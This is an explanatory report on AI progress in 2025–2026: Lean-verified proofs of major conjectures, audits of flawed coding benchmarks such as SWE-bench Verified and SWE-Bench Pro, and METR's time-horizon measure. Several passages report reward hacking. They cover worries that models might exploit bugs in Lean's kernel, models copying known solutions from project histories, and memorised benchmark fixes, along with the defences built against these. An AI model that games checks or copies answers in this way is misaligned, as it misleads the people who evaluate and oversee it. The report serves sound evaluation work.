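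Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. The model constructed an "exotic" sphere that has the same topology but no smooth match. The four-dimensional sphere is the analogue, in five-dimensional space, of an ordinary sphere's two-dimensional surface. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches them point for point. They are smoothly equivalent if such a map exists with no sharp corners or vertical slopes in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth, while its inverse, the cube root, is continuous but not smooth at zero because its tangent there is vertical.

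In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to measure the overall change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Frequently mentioned problems are not necessarily difficult, and some of the solutions involved a lot of human work, but neither point could account for such a large jump.

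Counterexamples can be easier to search for than proofs, but they appear to be a minority of AI results. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Yet the day after the release, the maintainers of Lean's library expressed full confidence that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

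They could do this because checking a formal proof does not require any trust in whoever produced it. The kernel applies the same rules to a line from Claude as to a line from a human expert. People still have to make sure that the check means what they think it means, though, and shortly before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions for this purpose in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four:

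| Question | Check on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem people mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement |
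| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independently written checkers accepted it |

Lean's kernel had recently had a bug that could let it accept a false proof. Buzzard raises the worry that AI systems will reward hack. A model rewarded for passing the kernel might find such a bug before people do. For the Riemann proof, two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

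*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel accepted the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein also confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, a proof could include its conclusion as an extra assumption.

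The formal statement is the part that needs human judgement. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a short, worthless proof.

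*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. Other theorems are harder to state. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard found that its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than an expert's careful reading.

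A Lean file can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, but readers could easily assume it did. One paper claimed to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. By mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

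The same gap exists for the Poincaré result. The formal proof establishes that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar notes that it leaves out the claim that there are infinitely many. It also uses a different argument from the lead paper, which relies on a theory that Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that the lead paper's argument might be nonsense, since nobody had yet checked it in Lean, and invited others to help write a formal proof of it.

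Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montréal, makes a more basic objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers doing so basically an appeal to authority, because a sceptical mathematician does not know a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves. This is correct for most readers, who will never run a checker. But this authority is unusually easy to challenge, because anyone with the skills and equipment can repeat the check. The equipment is an obstacle. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic supplied.

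Friedman's objection also suggests that a checker can't provide the understanding of a system's work that human oversight includes. The Lean checks made mathematicians certain of the Riemann hypothesis but didn't explain why it is true. Rubinstein began a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Another formal proof followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks. At about 76,000 lines, it is shorter and therefore easier to understand. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres quotes, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

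## What did AI systems achieve in software engineering, and how good were the tests?

Most software has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so programmers usually check code with tests, which run it on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests can miss faults in parts of a program they don't cover, and can reject correct code if the tests themselves are wrong. During 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, rose from about 40% to 80.9%. In 2026 OpenAI audited that benchmark, then the replacement it had recommended, and stopped recommending either. The faulty tests make exact scores unreliable, but they can explain only part of the rise.

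### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a report on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the project's own programmers later resolved it. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report included a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, and an error message showing that the function had used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The model has to find `kernS` in the library, work out why this input skips the line that sets `kern`, and edit the code, for example by making the function also skip the later line that uses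 `kern`. Programmers call such a set of edits a patch.

The benchmark software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. In this task, it checks that `kernS` now turns the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` into the right formula. The second set passed before the patch and must still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

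This is a good task because the test uses the same input as the bug report, so any correct fix should pass. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were less fair. OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, three to a task, and dropped the 68.3% that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

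The remaining tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that reviewers judged that an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. The fixes they expected to take less than 15 minutes changed five lines on average. The time estimates may be optimistic, since METR timed engineers on four of the "15-minute" tasks and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score therefore shows that a system can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python code, which is useful but only part of a software engineer's job.

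### Why the published scores differ

The best result on the benchmark was 41% in late 2024. Developers reported 74.9% by August 2025 and 80.9% by the end of the year. Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, wrote on Hacker News in April 2026 that Anthropic had reached 93.9% and that the benchmark was saturated.

Bengio and colleagues gave a lower figure of "over 60%" in October 2025 because they used results from Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself. Epoch's scores were often well below those the developers reported.

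Most of the difference comes from the scaffold. Epoch AI gives every model the same simple loop, with tools for running commands and editing files, whereas a developer can choose a scaffold that suits its model. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for an updated version of R1, but Brand and Denain measured 33% with Epoch's tools. They found that some models often called those tools incorrectly, which made the whole attempt fail. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold can shift even stronger models' scores, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Some scaffolds also submit the best-looking of several patches, so their scores are higher than a user would get from a single attempt.

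Testers also don't always run the same tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for two of its 2025 models because of technical problems, and Epoch AI uses 484. This matters much less than the scaffold, since leaving out 16 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Using the same scaffold for every model makes scores easier to compare, but a tailored scaffold gives a better idea of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 improved scores significantly. Epoch's earlier set-up therefore also seems to have held models back, so the developers' higher figures for 2025 were not simply exaggeration.

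### Programming contests

Contest problems test the ability to devise an algorithm and write a short program from scratch, which is a different skill from repairing a large project. They are also much harder to solve, though the programs are easy to mark.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems from leading programming contests for *LiveCodeBench Pro*. To reduce contamination, they captured each problem during the contest, before solutions appeared online. They sorted the problems by Codeforces rating, a scale on which a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem that has the same rating as they do. Problems rated up to 2,000 counted as easy, those up to 3,000 as medium, and the rest as hard.

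The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, with one attempt per problem and no tools such as web search or code execution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the medium problems with 25.4%. No model solved any of the hard problems, but more than 99.9% of human contestants can't solve them either. Still, o4-mini-high's overall rating put it in the top 1.5% of contestants.

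Olympiad medallists examined the failed programs. Models did well when they could combine known techniques, and badly when a problem depended on one unexpected insight or on careful treatment of special cases. The medallists also compared 125 failures by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating, and found that the model's mistakes were more often in the idea than in the code. The scores may be slightly too high. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the benchmark's public tests differ from the Codeforces originals and let some wrong solutions pass.

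*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models' scores with the medal thresholds of past contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have earned five bronze medals and one silver at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school pupils. The problems were old, so solutions may have been in the model's training data.

A better test came in September 2025 at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three students have five hours to solve new problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, while the best student team solved 11. OpenAI needed an unreleased model for the hardest problem. The contest does not use LiveCodeBench Pro's difficulty levels, so the results aren't directly comparable. Both companies also presumably spent far more on inference compute than the roughly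 10 cents per problem that o4-mini-high cost. Still, the failure on every hard problem in June poorly predicted what AI systems could do by September.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

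The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. For example, a report about pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for diagrams that show the type of each value. The original programmer wrote a function called `get_annotation` for this, and the tests import it by name. The report never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

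In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for requirements that are missing from the task description. One SymPy patch fixed three faults in the same function, so its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. OpenAI saw models fix that fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

The 138 audited tasks make up 27.6% of the benchmark. If 59.4% of them are flawed, that is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model could be expected to solve the other 418 (83.6%) from the report and the code alone. This assumes that tests outside the audit do not reject good patches, which is reasonable because o3 usually passed them. The calculation does not account for tests that accept bad patches.

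A score of 80.9% is therefore close to a fair ceiling of about 84%, and Anthropic's later score of 93.9% is well above it. The later score corresponds to about 469 passed tasks, so at least 51 of them must be among the 82 flawed ones.

A model can pass a flawed task by guessing the unstated requirement, perhaps from the style of the surrounding code, or by remembering the original fix. OpenAI began to suspect memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

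OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, adapting its approach over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix to Django's login code when given a task number and part of a sentence from the report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code that another fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only a task number. Bengio and colleagues had cited similar evidence in 2025 that models' output overlapped word for word with SWE-bench Verified problems by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks in other coding benchmarks.

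All three models had clearly seen some of the answers. But OpenAI looked for memorised text using prompts that ordinary tests do not use, and it did not estimate how many passes depended on memory. Its conclusion that higher scores no longer meant better programming is most convincing for the last few percentage points. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 tasks, roughly the number of near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

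The ceiling is also uncertain. In 2025 Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five top systems had solved, found 14 invalid, and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. OpenAI's estimate is probably better because OpenAI had more reviewers for each task and looked at more of the benchmark. But reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a good engineer could have inferred a missing requirement.

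### SWE-Bench Pro and its flaws

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

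The recommendation lasted less than five months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates its withdrawal to 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI had AI agents investigate them, with a researcher making the final decision, and separately had five engineers review each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). In particular, the engineers were more likely to notice tests that checked too little.

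If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, so at least 10.3 of the 80.3 points must come from broken tasks. That minimum is 7.7 points using the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4 using the engineers'.

Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. OpenAI had found overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, and both problems appeared again. They make good patches fail, as do misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

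The remaining flaw is that some tests check too little, which lets bad patches pass. One task from the forum software NodeBB asks the model to let people register with an invitation but no email address. The tests supply an email address every time, so a patch that still requires one can pass. This example comes from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post that appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The post used Claude to examine 100 random tasks and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests had copied a mistake from the original software, treating "is not one of" as "is one of", so only an incorrect program could pass.

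Models also passed some tests without solving the problems themselves. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes. This kind of reward hacking can succeed whether the task is sound or broken. To prevent it, Epoch AI deletes the later changes from that record and blocks internet access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

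OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise the benchmark. A rival's model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 80.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the broad finding doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. The February post had already reached a similar conclusion, and a commenter who checked the entire benchmark considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

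### How much of the gain was real?

We can roughly estimate the most that flawed tasks could have contributed to the rise in each benchmark's scores by assuming the worst case. In that case, all the early successes were on sound tasks, and the later model passed every flawed task through luck, memory or weak tests.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks | 16.4% | about 30% |
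| Early score | 41% | 23.3% |
| Later score | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Sound tasks solved early, at most | 49% | 33% |
| Sound tasks solved later, at least | 77% | 72% |

For SWE-bench Verified, the last figure is (80.9 − 16.4) / 83.6, or 77%. Even in this worst case, the share of sound tasks that models solved rose by 28 percentage points on one benchmark and 39 on the other. The 41% came from Epoch AI's data. A better scaffold might have raised it by 10 or 15 points, but the gain would still be substantial.

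This calculation can't rule out contamination or copying on the sound tasks. Tasks that models are unlikely to have seen provide better evidence. The ICPC problems were new, and the AI systems did as well as the best students. Models have also improved on FrontierCode, a benchmark whose tasks are not public. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest tasks, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 29.3%. That gain came in 2026, so it supports the general trend more than the exact size of the 2025 improvement.

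The audits undermine close comparisons between models. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, even though neither model had changed.

### Which tests do people trust in late 2026?

OpenAI did not name another replacement. It called for benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically to test models, instead of tasks that software collects from old projects.

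FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into an open-source project, would accept a model's patch. This is a stricter standard than passing tests, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential requirement. When a model has to write its own tests, the benchmark also runs them on the original code, where they should fail because the fault is still present.

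In one task, the model must send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the other lines directly to the screen. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass, but FrontierCode rejects the patch. If someone later changed the function, for example to save warnings in a file, most of the message would be missing.

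In November 2026 the Artificial Analysis index averaged three benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 unpublished tasks that involve changing real projects.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, in areas such as security and scientific computing.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how existing code works.

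On the first two, rule-based checks or AI judges look for reward hacking in the record of what the agent did. An agent that copies a published solution gets zero, but one that searches for a solution, finds nothing and then solves the problem itself keeps its score.

These findings are not settled. The index reached its eighth version within about seven months of its launch in May, and Terminal-Bench 4.1 corrected checks that had rejected valid solutions. AI models also do some of the grading, which introduces further errors. In OpenAI's second audit, the engineers found problems that the agents had missed.

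Cognition, which makes FrontierCode, also sells coding agents. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but its *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the newer benchmark "Not enough info". Keeping FrontierCode's tasks private helps prevent contamination but makes it hard for outsiders to do the kind of audit that exposed the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro.

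## How long a task can an AI agent finish by itself?

SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small repairs, whereas METR's time horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. By this measure, the best agents went from tasks of about one hour to about five hours during 2025, and reached about a working week by November 2026. The fast growth is much better established than the exact lengths, which are quite uncertain.

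### From timed people to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. It starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score as passed or failed. The set METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes debugging one failing test as a typical one-hour task and writing a simple browser game as an eight-hour one.

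METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals who average about five years of experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples, because one very slow person affects it less.

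The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so someone who knew it would often be faster. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

Next, each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR's reviewers look at runs that may involve reward hacking and correct the scores if necessary. Finally, a program fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

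p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, t / h is 1, so p is ½ whatever the value of β. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the ratio of t to h, so doubling a task's length from one hour to two counts as the same step as doubling it from four to eight. The program finds the h and β that best fit the passes and failures. It also gives related tasks less weight, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

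### GPT-5 as an example

METR's first estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon, in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that relayed METR's results. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. For p to be 0.8, (t / h)^β has to equal 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. This gives

β = ln 0.25 / ln (25 / 137) ≈ 0.815

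An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, about 3.5 times the horizon. Since 3.5^0.815 is about 2.78, GPT-5's predicted chance of success is 1 / 3.78, or 26%. The same calculation works for other lengths:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An agent's success rate falls fairly slowly as tasks get longer. An agent with a horizon of a little over two hours has some chance of finishing a full day's work, but it fails a third of one-hour tasks. Someone deciding whether to leave GPT-5 unsupervised might care more about its 80% horizon of 25 minutes than its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and might want a success rate much higher than 80%. The formula would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because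 measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

### Difficulty, not running time

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for a task, which serves as a measure of its difficulty. METR explicitly rejects the common reading that an agent can work alone for two hours. When an agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, because it writes code quickly, looks fewer things up and often gets a program right in one go.

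An agent can also run for days without having a long time horizon. A person would need a thousand hours to solve a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the problems between them. METR wants long tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complicated system in which every fix reveals another problem.

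A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some of the failures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI models. Of the sets of attempts at a task, 83% were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

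The curve also doesn't show at what point in a task an agent goes wrong. If an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its success rate would halve with each additional 137 minutes, and GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task only 9% of the time, not 26%. The curve could be flatter than this because agents become more dependable after the early part of a job, or because the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, even if no single task gets safer as it goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed METR's individual runs and found no evidence that the risk of failure declines during a task. That result assumes that the first hour of a long task is about as risky as a whole one-hour task, and the assumption failed when the paper tested it on a simpler, controlled task. How an agent's risk of failure changes over a long task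 is still largely unknown.

### The rise during 2025

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, compares estimates from the original set of 170 tasks with estimates from the new set of 228. These are the 50% horizons of the main 2025 models in hours, with the 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | METR's first result | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
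| o3 | April | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
| Grok 4 | July | 1.8 (0.8–3.9) | not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | August | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 2.0 (1.0–4.2) | not re-estimated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 2.9 (1.4–6.9) | not re-estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December | 4.8 (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |

The intervals of neighbouring models overlap so much that the table can't really show whether GPT-5 was better than Grok 4. The overall rise is still clear, because on the new tasks the bottom of Claude Opus 4.5's interval is well above the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

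GPT-5's horizon rose 55% between the two columns, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mostly to the different tasks and to chance, and only a little to the new software that runs the tests. A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

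An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^1.71, or about 3.3. Small differences in doubling time add up quickly:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
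| New tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| New tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A task length of one hour would grow in two years to about 11 hours at the first rate and about 48 hours at the third.

The new tasks made progress look faster because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is a reason not to put much weight on the change. The 131-day doubling time has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and the 165-day estimate from the original tasks is just outside it. Measured from 2019, the doubling time is about 196 days with either set of tasks, but METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models.

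Progress looks likely to have sped up in 2025, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which models and tasks one includes. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by then, but it had not happened. Claude Opus 4.5 then brought a large jump at the end of the year. On the new tasks, the horizon grew 5.3-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two points with such wide intervals can't establish whether progress sped up, and in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) argues that METR's data fit several different growth paths.

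### Too few long tasks

The original set had just 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, as the forum user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Most of the leading models of 2025 had horizons in that range, so those tasks largely determined their positions on the chart.

A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon by hours, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Alexander Barry of METR recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, since a developer could have trained on them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five AI research tasks, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 completed every time and Claude Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained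 on any of the public tasks, and the model is also good at similar tasks elsewhere, so the high scores may well be genuine.

METR's new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. It reduced the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Barry still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

Shash42 also argued, more radically, that the exponential trend is close to being built into the method, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. The objection has some merit, since the curve works with ratios of time and a steady gain in the number of tasks solved therefore tends to appear as exponential growth in hours. But the method does not make the gains steady. Nguyen and Fithian note that the fit does not use release dates, which means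 that a year of slow progress would have appeared as a flatter line.

### How reliable are the human times?

METR uses an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, either because nobody attempted them or because too few people succeeded. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, where they matter most for the newest models. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times.

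Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three. Errors this large can bias the results. If many tasks really take eight hours and the estimates vary widely, most tasks labelled "20 hours" will be ones whose length someone overestimated, and an agent that solves them gets too much credit. When Barry tried to correct for this, the best models' 50% horizons fell by about 30%, though he couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task above eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

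There is also an error in the other direction, because METR uses only the successful human attempts. A task that half the people fail therefore looks as short as one that everybody finishes in the same time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failed attempts into account and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. The two corrections would roughly cancel, since raising a horizon by 28% to 47% and then cutting it by 30% leaves between 90% and 103% of the original, although the corrections may not be independent.

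ErnestScribbler's main finding is that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in METR's human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the human times were all 2.3 times too long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be 26 minutes instead of one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5's would be 2.3 hours instead of 5.3. The second would still be 5.3 times the first, so the doubling time would stay the same.

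An error can change the trend only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests one that he could not test, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. This would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and progress on long tasks would then be faster than the chart shows.

### How much depends on the curve?

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail at trivial ones. A few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which changes the estimate for tasks that take hours.

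Barry demonstrated the problem by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then fitting the curve again. The changed results were at least as good as the real ones on every task, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Without the occasional failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, so it stayed above 80% up to longer task lengths but fell below 50% at a shorter one.

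He also tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all the results stayed inside METR's confidence intervals, partly because those intervals are wide. METR had also mistakenly used a setting that penalised steep curves. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the estimates for late 2025 in the table above are probably a little high.

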